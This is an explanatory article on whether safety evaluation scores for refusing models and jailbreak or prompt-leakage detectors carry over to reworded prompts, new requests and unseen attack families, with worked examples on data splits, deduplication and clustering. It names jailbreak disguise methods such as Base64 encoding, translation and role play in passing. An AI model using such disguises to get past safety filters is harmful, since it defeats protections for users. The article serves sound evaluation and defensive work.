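# How far AI safety evaluation scores carry over to unseen task families and rewordings

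## What a safety score says about prompts that were not tested

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a finite list of prompts or tasks and reports a score. The score may be the share of harmful requests that a language model refuses, or the share of attacks that a filter in front of a model catches. Developers, auditors and regulators use these scores when deciding whether to release a system, but they care mostly about prompts outside the test, since users and attackers write their own.

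Knowing that a filter catches 99% of the attacks in its test set, or that a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests, is not enough to predict how the system will do on other prompts. That also depends on how much the new prompts differ from the tested ones, and on how closely the tested ones resembled each other and the system's training data.

### Items, clusters, families and splits

An *item* is one prompt, scenario or task in an evaluation, which the evaluator scores once or several times. Two items are *near-duplicates* if they differ only in wording or trivial detail, so that solving one is almost the same as solving the other. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the way to pick a lock?" are near-duplicates. A *paraphrase cluster* is a set of items that express the same request, or test the same thing, in different words. A *task family* is a broader group of clusters that share a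 source, a template, an attack method or a skill. Lock-picking, car theft and cheque forgery might form three clusters in a family of plainly worded criminal requests. The same three requests inside a role-play script would belong to another family. Evaluators partly choose where to draw the line between families.

A *detector* is a classifier that labels prompts or outputs as harmful or benign. One common kind, the *probe*, reads a model's internal activations instead of the text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts. The probe's input was the last-layer activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the prompt was malicious. Researchers often grade such detectors by *AUC*, the probability that the detector scores a random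 harmful item above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe reached an AUC of 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into five parts and tests on each part a detector trained on the other four.

How impressive that result is depends on how the evaluator divided the data. A *random split* assigns each item independently to training or test, while a *grouped split* keeps every member of a cluster or family on the same side. Fomin had pooled 18 public datasets, about 105,000 items, so a random split put items from each dataset on both sides. Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and several only benign ones, including a collection of business emails from the company Enron. A probe can score well on such data by learning what Enron emails look like, without learning anything about attacks. *Leave-one-dataset-out*,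 the grouped split used here, trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The same kind of probe reached 0.912 under this procedure.

### Rewordings, new requests and new families

People use a safety score to support three claims. The rewording claim is that the score holds for new wordings of requests that the evaluation covers. The cluster claim is that it holds for new requests from the families that the evaluation covers. The family claim is that it holds for attack methods, templates or topics outside those families. Release decisions usually rely on the family claim, because attackers keep inventing new methods, but most evaluations provide weaker evidence for it than for the other two.

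To test the rewording claim for a detector, an evaluator puts some wordings of a request in the training set and other wordings of the same request in the test set. To test the cluster claim, the evaluator must put all wordings of a request in the same set, while other requests from its family stay in training. To test the family claim, the evaluator must keep every cluster of a family out of training, threshold tuning and model selection. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the level above, because a detector could recognise ten new wordings of the lock-picking question and still miss the one about car theft.

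Researchers have met the same problem in systems that translate English questions into database queries. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, pointed out that the standard split put each question in either the training set or the test set, but let the same query appear in both with different phrasing and names. They proposed a complementary "query split", which replaces names with variables, treats queries that are then identical as one, and puts each query and all its questions in the same set. Whether the old split was a fair test, they wrote, "depends on what we wish to evaluate". If a dataset covers everything users will want to know, robustness to phrasing is the right thing to measure. But a system that has learned to answer which courses Professor Smith teaches and which courses meet on Fridays should also be able to answer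 a question about Professor Smith's Friday courses, and the old split does not test that. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey, describes a still stricter split, in which the system never sees the test databases during training. Splitting by question, query or database corresponds fairly closely to splitting safety prompts by rewording, cluster or family.

The same splitting procedure can test different claims on different datasets. The Advising dataset, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built from students' questions about university courses, has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, or about 22 questions per query, so a random split tests little besides rewording. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions and nearly as many distinct queries, so a random split is close to a query split. But more than half of WikiSQL follows a single pattern (fetch one column where another column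 equals some value). A dataset can have almost no near-duplicates and still be narrow. Such a dataset supports the cluster claim but provides almost no evidence about new families.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinctions in testing detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. The researchers collected 43,523 items from nine public sources and prepared three versions of the dataset. The first mixes all nine sources and splits them at random. The second uses four sources for training and the other five for testing. The third takes the randomly split items and disguises their text with 3 for e, misspellings and invisible symbols. The researchers write that these versions "answer different generalisation questions", and their results support this. Classifiers based on word frequencies,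 which need little compute, matched fine-tuned language models on the random split, failed on the unseen sources, and beat the same language models on the disguised text. Disguising the characters leaves the request unchanged, so the third version tests the rewording claim, though more harshly than ordinary paraphrase would.

A detector can score well on attack families left out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates AdvGuard, which detects queries that try to extract the hidden instructions an operator has given to a model. The researchers used four families of attack. In each round, they left one family out of training and validation and tested on it, with about 2,000 test examples, half of them benign. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that it can detect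 attacks from unseen families, although four families are few and the next one may resemble them less than they resemble each other. The false-alarm result supports a weaker claim, covering only benign prompts similar to those in training, because the researchers split the benign prompts into disjoint training, validation and test sets but did not leave out one kind at a time.

### A claim that fits its test

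*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) is a good example of limiting a claim to what the evidence supports. The method is meant to repair fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a special job and may have lost some of their safety training as a result. In the main version, Han and Takahashi run harmful and benign prompts through the original safety-trained model and take the average difference between its internal activations on the two kinds. They then write that direction into the weights of the fine-tuned models as a small patch. They fitted the direction on about 60% of the prompts in each of 15 public benchmarks, 12,538 prompts in all, and scored the patched models on the remaining 40%. Across eight variants of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the mean safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100.

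No prompt is in both the fitting set and the held-out set. Han and Takahashi describe the two sets as "prompt-disjoint but drawn from the same benchmark pools", and they claim only that the patch generalises within those benchmarks. Even that claim may be slightly too strong. They shuffled the benchmarks prompt by prompt and report no step that groups near-duplicates, so a held-out prompt may have a rewording among the fitting prompts. The result supports the rewording claim, but it supports the cluster claim only to the extent that such pairs are rare.

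Their caution is justified, because the choice of fitting prompts mattered a good deal. In one experiment they replaced only the benign fitting prompts, swapping those from the benchmarks for general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. For one model, the patch had lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 4.8 points with the benchmark prompts, but it raised the score by 1.2 points with the Alpaca prompts. Since changing the prompt pool can reverse the sign of an effect, the effect can't be assumed to carry over to an untested pool.

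### Who controls the training data

In the evaluations discussed so far, the evaluator could choose the training data. Someone who trains a detector can leave out a wording, a cluster or a family, retrain, and see how the results change. An outside evaluator scoring a finished model cannot do this, because the developer has already chosen the training data, often without publishing it.

The three claims still make sense for a finished model, but to test them the evaluator has to write new wordings of the tested requests, new requests from the same families, or requests from families that the evaluation lacked. The evaluator also has to ask how many separate requests the score is based on. If a model refuses 98% of 500 prompts, and the prompts come in clusters of four that the model treats alike, the evaluator has evidence about only 125 separate requests. The training data may also have included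 the test items or close equivalents. This would be a case of *leakage*, in which information about test items reaches training or model selection and raises the test score.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which are ready-made detectors of harmful prompts released by companies such as Meta, Google and IBM. The researchers compared the models' scores on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their scores on 145 prompts they wrote themselves, and found a gap that varied in size from model to model. They attribute the gap to style, because the public prompts are openly harmful and easy to match on surface patterns, while the new ones wrap the request in a professional context. This is plausible, but prior exposure could also explain some or all of the gap, since the developers may have trained on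 the public prompts and cannot have trained on the new ones. Testing the models on new prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones would help separate the two explanations. If a guard model did as well on those as on the published prompts, prior exposure would be a poor explanation.

Han and Takahashi chose the prompts for fitting their patch, but they took the fine-tuned models from a public hub, and several of those models have no documented training dataset. Their split therefore keeps the test prompts out of the data used to fit the patch, but those prompts may have been in the models' own training data. Because they compare each model with and without the patch on the same prompts, much of the effect of earlier exposure probably cancels out of the difference, though it would still affect the absolute scores.

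### A classifier that only copies

A small made-up case shows how much the answers can differ. The items in a collection come in clusters of four that share a label, and half of the clusters are harmful. The classifier cannot recognize harm. If the training data contains another item from the same cluster as the test item (a sibling), the classifier copies the sibling's label. Otherwise, it picks one of the two labels at random, with equal probability.

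If the evaluator holds out a random 20% of the items, each of a test item's three siblings also lands in the test set with probability 0.2, so the chance that none of them is in training is 0.2³ = 0.008. The classifier copies the right label in 99.2% of cases and guesses in the other 0.8%, where it is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.992 + 0.004 = 99.6%. If the evaluator holds out whole clusters instead, no test item has a sibling in training, and the expected accuracy is 50%.

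AUC does not reveal the problem either. If the classifier outputs 1 when it copies "harmful", 0 when it copies "benign" and 0.5 when it finds no sibling, it never ranks a harmful item below a benign one under the random split. It ties them only when both lack siblings, so its AUC is about 0.99997.

The inflation depends on the size of the clusters and on how much of the data the evaluator holds out:

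| Items per cluster | Accuracy, random 20% as test set | Accuracy, random 50% as test set | Accuracy, whole clusters as test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93.8% | 50% |

Pairs are enough to take a useless classifier to 90%. With single items, random and grouped splits agree, as they should.

The 99.6% is calculated correctly, and it is a sound forecast if future prompts are all rewordings of requests in the training data. It therefore supports the rewording claim, but it is no evidence for the other two. The classifier is also less artificial than it looks. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a similar working program, which picks a query template from the training set and decides which words of the question fill its slots. The program cannot produce a query whose template is missing from training, so it must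 fail completely on a query split. On the ordinary split, it was competitive with earlier published systems on several datasets.

Real detectors lie somewhere between copying and understanding. If a detector gets every test item with a sibling in training right, its accuracy under the random split is *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*, where *c* is the share of test items that have such a sibling and *g* is the detector's accuracy on the rest. With *c* at 0.9, a detector that is right on 80% of new requests scores 98%. In the clusters of four, where *c* is 0.992, a detector that is right on 95% of new requests scores 99.96%, and the coin-tosser scores 99.6%. On a test set of 1,000 items, that is an expected 0.4 errors against 4, a difference that chance could easily hide. Under a grouped split, the two detectors would score 95% and 50%.

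An evaluator who knew which test items had siblings could skip the formula and score the others separately, but siblings are hard to find. Majhi and colleagues checked their random split by comparing MD5 hashes, which are short codes computed from the exact text, and found no overlap between training and test. Because one extra comma changes the hash, this check rules out identical copies but leaves *c* unknown for rewordings.

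## Grouping test items into paraphrase clusters and task families

An evaluator has to work out which items belong together before splitting a dataset by group or counting how many separate requests a score covers. Hashes find only identical copies, and no other single method finds every rewording, so it makes sense to combine several methods. The best starting point is a record of where each item came from. Comparing the items can then find links missing from the record.

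### Where each item came from

Many safety datasets are built from a much shorter list of requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems that screen prompts and answers for harm. Its jailbreak dataset contains 6,406 prompts made from 720 plain requests, 620 of them harmful. Each request appears in up to nine disguised versions. Eight of these use one technique each, such as encoding the text, translating it into a language that models handle poorly, or hiding it among harmless questions. The ninth uses one of five psychological techniques, such as role play or an appeal to authority. An evaluator who knows which plain request each prompt came from can sort the prompts into 720 clusters without comparing any text.

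Text comparison alone would miss many of these links. Base64, one of the encodings in the dataset, turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits that looks nothing like the original. An evaluator could decode it before comparing, but would have to anticipate every method used to disguise the text.

Separate datasets can also share requests. Waibl and colleagues took the 720 requests in their jailbreaks from their own dataset of plain prompts, so a detector trained on the plain prompts and tested on the jailbreaks would see the same requests in new disguises. Collections by different authors can overlap too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the quality of public sets of harmful prompts, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT takes 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench, and Golchin and Wetter removed these before using both sets. If an evaluator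 left them in, a leave-one-dataset-out test would have the same prompts in its training and test data.

Templates, generators and human writers are also worth recording. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a cleaned version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The researchers found many very similar questions in the original, including 119 about the founding dates of different Colombian municipalities. Such questions often seemed to come from the same person, but OpenAI had not released writer IDs, so the researchers had to find similar questions by comparing text.

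Two items that share a writer or template are not necessarily near-duplicates. Someone who knows when one municipality was founded may not know when another was, so it is better to treat the 119 questions as a family than as a cluster. Items with different parents can also be rewordings of each other if two people wrote the same request, so an evaluator still has to compare the parents. Comparing parents avoids the disguises in the finished items and takes much less work, because 720 parents form 258,840 pairs, while 6,406 prompts form about 20.5 million.

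### Shared strings

The simplest text comparison counts the strings of characters that two items share. A *shingle* is a run of *k* consecutive characters (or words). Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, gives the example of "abcab", whose two-character shingles are ab, bc and ca. In practice *k* is often 8, 9 or 10. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that occur in at least one of them. Changing a word affects only the shingles that overlap it, so a lightly edited copy of a long document keeps most of its shingles.

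Prompts are short, so changing one word can remove half of their shingles. In lower case and without spaces, "How do I pick a lock?" has nine eight-character shingles, and its paraphrase "What's the way to pick a lock?" has 17. They share three, all from the ending "pickalock?", so their similarity is 3/23, or 0.13. "How do I pick a book?" also has nine shingles and shares four with the first question, for a similarity of 4/14, or 0.29. The question about a book therefore scores as more similar to the first question than the paraphrase does.

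Comparing every pair of items takes too long in large collections. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days to compare at a million comparisons per second. *MinHash* and *locality-sensitive hashing* avoid most of these comparisons.

MinHash replaces each text with a short signature. It puts all the shingles in the collection into a random order and records the first one that each text contains. Two texts get the same entry when, of all the shingles that occur in either text, the one that comes first is in both. Each of these shingles is equally likely to come first, so the probability of a match is the number of shared shingles divided by the total, which is the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives a signature of 100 entries, and the share of matching entries estimates the similarity. For a pair with a true similarity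 of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Programs use hash functions instead of random orders, which would take too long to compute.

Comparing the signatures of all pairs would still be slow, so locality-sensitive hashing cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* entries. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every entry of at least one band, and the program examines only the candidates. If *s* is the Jaccard similarity of two texts, they agree on a whole band with probability *s*^*r* and disagree somewhere in it with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. They disagree somewhere in all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

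1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

Leskovec calculates this for 20 bands of five entries each. The other two columns below use the same formula and also have signatures of 100 entries.

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 | 50 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (the lock-picking pair) | 0.08% | under 0.01% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | under 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1.0% | over 99.99% |
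| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% | over 99.99% |

With 20 bands of five, the program finds nearly all near-copies but almost always misses the lock-picking pair. Changing the bands would not help much. With 50 bands of two, the lock-picking pair becomes a candidate more than half the time, but "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a book?" become a candidate pair about 99% of the time. When the program then computes the exact similarities, the paraphrase scores 0.13 and the book question scores 0.29, so any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the book question. A better search for shared strings would not fix this, because paraphrases share few of them. For the same reason, removing test items from training data by string matching leaves most rewordings in place.

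Most safety evaluations are small enough that an evaluator can skip the hashing and compute every similarity exactly. Even the roughly 105,000 prompts that Fomin pooled from 18 datasets form only 5.5 billion pairs, which take about an hour and a half to compare at a million comparisons per second. Hashing becomes necessary when comparing test items with a language model's training corpus.

Some string methods, such as TF-IDF, reduce the influence of stock phrases. TF-IDF gives each word in a text a weight that rises with its frequency in that text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it, so "how" counts for little and "Colombian" for a lot. *SimpleQA Verified* computed the similarity between TF-IDF vectors and reviewed every case above 0.4 by hand. TF-IDF handles shared openings better than shingles do, but it treats "purchase" and "buy" as unrelated words.

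### Similar meaning

An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Evaluators usually compare two vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding model can link "purchase" to "buy", and it should give the two lock-picking questions a high cosine similarity.

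Embedding similarity also produces false links, because texts can share a topic or format without making the same request. Golchin and Wetter warn that safety prompts often begin with the same words, which can make all their similarity scores high and therefore uninformative. Partly to reduce this effect, they chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model tuned for clustering and search. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) combined four existing collections of harmful requests with 747 of their own, then used the same model to remove overlaps above a similarity of 0.90. They also considered a threshold of 0.80, which would have flagged 8.2% of the requests, but found that it often grouped requests with different meanings.

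Embeddings can also miss links between test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to those in public tests. For two sets of programming problems, the researchers checked whether the training texts closest to each test problem were semantic duplicates, meaning the same problem in other words. When they checked more matches per test problem, they found duplicates for more of the problems, so some duplicates must have ranked below texts that were not duplicates. They also report that a substantial portion of the matches with similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, which implies that others were not.

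The result also depends on which text the model embeds. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes exam questions from textbook chapters and discards repeats. The system embeds each question together with its correct answer. This probably helps separate questions that share a template but ask for different facts, like those about Colombian towns. Harmful requests have no answer key, so an evaluator would have to write a short description of each request's goal instead.

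A language model can also judge whether two items ask for the same thing. This is the most flexible method, since the evaluator can define "the same" in the instructions. Asking whether a full answer to one item would also answer the other comes close to the definition of a near-duplicate. The exam-writing system uses a broader definition. It instructs its question writer to avoid any question that a student could solve with the same mental steps as an earlier one, so two sums with different numbers would count as repeats. A judge given that instruction would group items that test the same skill, many of which would not be rewordings of each other.

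To avoid judging every pair, evaluators can use embeddings to find each item's ten nearest neighbours and send only those pairs to the judge. With 720 requests, this means at most 7,200 decisions instead of 258,840. The judge can remove false links among these pairs, but it cannot add a link that the embedding search missed.

Judges also make mistakes. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, reviews earlier work on language models as graders, which found that the order of the options affects a judge's rankings and that judges agree less on open-ended questions of quality than on questions with a checkable answer. Whether two requests are "the same" is somewhere between these two kinds of question. In the *FUSE* experiments, a judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but scored them 18 to 24 points higher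 on a 100-point scale. A judge of duplicates could likewise rank pairs sensibly but draw the line between "same" and "different" in the wrong place. Evaluators can find this out only by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same pairs. They should also ask about each pair in both orders, and check that the judge does not decline to discuss harmful requests.

### From linked pairs to clusters

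All of these methods link pairs of items, but a split needs clusters. The simplest rule puts two items in the same cluster if a path of links connects them, however long the path. These clusters are the *connected components* of the graph. The usual algorithm for finding them, *union-find*, starts with every item in its own group, then goes through the links one at a time and merges any two groups that a link joins. The groups that remain at the end are the connected components.

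This rule can join unrelated items. In the table below, similarity is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of words in two prompts, and the cut-off for a link is 0.7.

| Prompt | Similarity to the prompt above it | Similarity to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How do I boil a carrot? | – | – |
| How do I boil a potato? | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| How do I plant a potato? | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| How do I plant a tree? | 0.71 | 0.50 |
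| How do I climb a tree? | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| What's the best way of cooking a carrot in water? | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Each of the first five prompts differs from its neighbour by one word, so the two share five of the seven distinct words between them. Union-find merges the prompts about boiling a carrot and boiling a potato, then adds those about planting a potato, planting a tree and climbing a tree. All five end up in one cluster, even though boiling carrots has nothing to do with climbing trees. The last prompt, the only true paraphrase of the first, stays outside. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering*, a chapter of a textbook on information retrieval, calls this effect *chaining*. It explains that the merging rule depends only on the two closest members of two clusters, however far apart the others are.

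*Complete-link* clustering is stricter. It measures the similarity of two clusters by their least similar members, so with a cut-off of 0.7, every pair inside a cluster must have a similarity of at least 0.7. In the example, no cluster can then hold more than two prompts. The method might pair the two boiling questions, pair the two planting questions, and leave the climbing question alone. But all four links are equally strong, so a different order of merging could just as well pair the two potato questions and leave the carrot question alone. A related weakness, according to the textbook chapter, is that a single outlying document can change the whole clustering.

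If the evaluator keeps each connected component on one side of a train-test split, no pair above the cut-off can have one item in training and the other in the test. This guarantee makes up for much of the chaining, and complete-link clustering lacks it. In the first outcome above, the two potato questions are in different clusters although their similarity is 0.71, so the split may separate them. An evaluator who wants smaller clusters can do better by using connected components and checking the links that hold the largest ones together. In the example, a person or a judge would reject the link between boiling a potato and planting one, splitting the cluster into cooking and gardening questions.

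Another option is to thin the dataset until no links remain. The exam-writing system does this greedily, going through the questions in order and dropping any that is too similar to one it has already kept. With the five chained prompts, it keeps the first, third and fifth if it follows the order of the table, but only the second and fourth if it starts with those two. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) removes this dependence on order by looking for the largest set of prompts in which no two are linked (a maximum independent set). For the chain, that set has three prompts, whereas keeping one prompt per connected component would leave only one.

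Thinning leaves no linked pairs, so even a random split cannot separate any. But it also removes the alternative wordings that the evaluator needs to test the rewording claim. Thinning suits someone who wants a shorter benchmark or a count of distinct requests, while grouping suits someone who wants to train and test on all the data.

### Choosing a cut-off

Published cut-offs cannot simply be copied, because they depend on the measure, the embedding model and the text.

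| Source | Text and measure | Cut-off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter | Harmful prompts, cosine of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | 0.90 | 520 prompts become 207 |
| Gallivanone and colleagues | Harmful requests, same embedding model | 0.90 | 7,826 requests remain |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Factual questions, cosine of Gemini embeddings | 0.77 | 3,095 questions become 2,871 |
| *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | Question plus answer, cosine of text-embedding-3-small embeddings | 0.90 | Drops the later of two similar questions |
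| Jin and colleagues | Dangerous-capability queries, Jaccard on 8-character shingles | 0.80 | 200 queries become 162 |

A cosine similarity of 0.77 between Gemini embeddings may indicate a closer match than 0.85 from another model. *SimpleQA Verified* says only that 0.77 "works well" for identifying questions that are too similar. To choose a cut-off more carefully, an evaluator can label a sample of pairs by hand. The evaluator should sort the pairs into bands of similarity, label a fixed number from each band, and weight each band's results by the number of pairs in it. A simple random sample would be nearly useless because almost all pairs are unrelated.

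Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, which form 499,500 pairs, and people label 200 pairs from each of four bands.

| Similarity | Pairs in the band | Rewordings among the labelled pairs | Estimated rewordings in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Below 0.7 | 495,500 | 0% | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.9 creates 300 links, 95% of them right, but finds only 28% of the estimated 1,005 rewordings. A cut-off of 0.8 finds 70% of the rewordings, and about 70% of its links are right. A cut-off of 0.7 finds all the rewordings, but three quarters of its 4,000 links are wrong.

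Finding no rewordings among the 200 random pairs in the last row is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share of up to about 1.5%. In a band of 495,500 pairs, that is over 7,000 rewordings. Hand-labelling random pairs can therefore show how many links are false, but it gives little information about how many rewordings are missing. If provenance shows that some requests are deliberate rewordings of others, the evaluator already has a set of true pairs and can count how many reach the cut-off. That count applies only to rewordings of the same kind, and a program's paraphrases may stay closer to the original than a person's would.

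False links also do more damage than their share suggests, because union-find merges all the clusters they connect. If false links fell at random among 1,000 items, about 500 would be enough to start forming one giant cluster. Real false links are not random, but the 2,995 at a cut-off of 0.7 would very likely join most of the dataset. It helps to check the size of the largest cluster and read a few of its members before settling on a cut-off.

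A missed link can leave a rewording of a test item in the training data, which raises the score just as siblings do under a random split. If 10% of test items have such a rewording, a detector that fails on 20% of new requests may appear to fail on only 18%, and evaluators can't detect the problem from the result alone.

A false link keeps unrelated items on the same side of the split. This leaves fewer groups to divide, and the training data may lose everything that resembles a test item. For example, holding out the cluster of five chained prompts also removes every question about gardening and climbing from training. The test of new requests then becomes partly a test of new topics, which is usually harder. Unusually large clusters are a sign of this error, which tends to make a system look worse than it is. For a safety claim, underestimating a system is usually better than overestimating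 it, so it makes sense to lean towards a lower cut-off when splitting data.

In dataset cleaning, by contrast, a false link deletes a distinct item, so Gallivanone and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.90.

### What two audits found

Golchin and Wetter checked for repetition in two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (its 200 standard prompts). They embedded every prompt with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, computed the cosine similarity of all pairs within each dataset, and tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.99. At each cut-off, they called a prompt unique if no other prompt in its dataset reached that similarity with it. Because there is no agreed definition of "highly similar", they took random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, as a baseline.

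At a similarity cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. Over 45% of AdvBench prompts still had a near-identical partner at 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its own GSM8K sample. The larger GSM8K sample had more duplicates than the smaller one (about 6% against 3.5%), although both came from the same collection. The sample sizes had to be matched because an item in a larger sample is more likely to have a near-duplicate.

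The 11% of AdvBench prompts counted as unique are the 57 or so that have no close partner. The rest form groups of unknown size, and each group adds at least one more request to the total. If all 520 prompts came in pairs, for example, none would be unique, but there would still be 260 different requests. Golchin and Wetter's later step gives a better count of different requests. They grouped the prompts at a cut-off of 0.9 and kept one at random from each group, which left 207 prompts from AdvBench. By this count, each request appears about two and a half times on average.

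The count of 207 is only as reliable as the 0.9 threshold's ability to separate rewordings from prompts that merely sound alike. Golchin and Wetter say that prompts above this threshold share sentence structure and malicious intent, and give examples. But AdvBench prompts are short commands with similar openings, which inflates their similarity, while mathematics problems are longer and describe different situations. Some of the gap between AdvBench and GSM8K may therefore reflect format. The results are also sensitive to the cut-off. In HarmBench, 16% of prompts matched another at 0.85, but grouping at 0.9 removed none of the 200. The audit leaves little doubt that AdvBench is very repetitive, but 207 is a rough count.

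Jin and colleagues compiled 200 open-ended queries about chemistry and biology from three public benchmarks to see how actionable a model's answers are when it complies. To check for redundancy, they converted the text to lower case, stripped the whitespace, and compared all 19,900 pairs by Jaccard similarity on eight-character shingles. No two queries were identical, and the highest similarity was 0.974, but at a cut-off of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, which left 162.

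All 38 came from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Its 66 queries form 28 groups. Eighteen groups contain one query each, and the other ten contain 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The 134 queries from other sources have no near-copies by this measure.

The number 162 also depends on the cut-off. Jin and colleagues report that 155 pairs reach a similarity of 0.50. The 28 groups contain at most 143 pairs in total, so at least 12 of the 155 pairs connect different groups. A cut-off of 0.50 would have merged some of the groups and left fewer than 162. Shingles miss paraphrases, so even the groups at 0.50 would probably not include every repeated question.

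Duplicated queries can shift an average score if they differ from the rest. Jin and colleagues note that duplicates make error bars too narrow but argue that they do not shift the average in expectation. Their own table of reweighted scores shows a shift for Claude Opus 4.5, which refused or returned an empty reply on 46 of the 200 queries, or 23.0%. When the researchers gave each group of near-copies the weight of a single query, the figure rose to 28.4%. That is 46 out of 162, which is possible only if none of the 46 queries had a near-copy. The model had answered all the duplicated laboratory questions, which lowered its original rate of unusable answers. The order of the models by expected harm hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.99), so the duplicates affected the absolute numbers more than the comparison between models.

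Jin and colleagues also compared the 200 queries with 298 scenarios used to test whether models give in under repeated pressure. No scenario reached a similarity of 0.50 with any query, and they concluded that the two sets contain different questions. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because a scenario could place the same request in a story and share hardly any shingles with the query. Comparing embeddings of the underlying goals would be a better test. Jin and colleagues did not check for duplicates within the 298 scenarios or within the 3,773 multiple-choice questions used to measure knowledge.

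### Drawing task families

Evaluators can decide fairly definitively whether two test items belong in the same paraphrase cluster by asking whether solving one all but solves the other. No such test exists for task families, which evaluators can define by source, attack method, harm category or skill. The claim that a system handles unseen families means something different under each definition.

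| Families by | What is new in the test | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | The authors' style, format and labelling rules | Requests and attack methods that several datasets share |
| Attack method | The disguise | The requests under the disguise |
| Harm category | The topic | The disguises and the style of the dataset |
| Skill | The knowledge or steps that the task requires | The topic and the format |

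Each prompt in the jailbreak dataset of Waibl and colleagues has a parent request and a technique, so what a test measures depends on which of the two the evaluator holds out. Holding out one of the nine versions of each request, such as the encoded one, tests the detector on an unseen attack method, but the detector has been trained on the other eight versions of all 720 requests. Holding out a fifth of the requests (144) instead tests it on new requests that use techniques from its training data.

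To test both at once, the evaluator has to train on the other 576 requests in the other eight versions and test on the 144 held-out requests in the held-out version. Ignoring the 74 translations missing from the dataset because they failed a quality check, this gives 4,608 training prompts and 144 test prompts. The remaining 1,728 prompts, more than a quarter of the total, go unused because they combine a held-out request with a training version or a training request with the held-out version.

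Families can also be narrow or broad. Waibl and colleagues count Base64 and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, as variants of one technique, encoding. Encoding is one of six techniques in a group they call language and symbol obfuscation. A detector trained on Base64 and tested on ROT13 has technically been tested on an unseen attack. So has a detector trained only on role play and similar tricks and tested on the whole obfuscation group, but that test is probably much harder. A report that claims success on "unseen attacks" should therefore name the attacks used in training.

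Family labels often coincide with other differences between test items, such as which model wrote them. In this dataset, a version of GLM-4.7-Flash wrote the scenarios for the psychological techniques, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the translations. If a detector trained without the psychological techniques did badly on them, the cause could be the tactics or the unfamiliar prose of the model that wrote the scenarios. Waibl and colleagues took precautions against this in their plain prompts by mixing hand-written, published and machine-written prompts in most harm categories. They also had a language model paraphrase the 380 machine-written prompts to remove traces of the generator, though the paraphrasing model may have left traces of its own.

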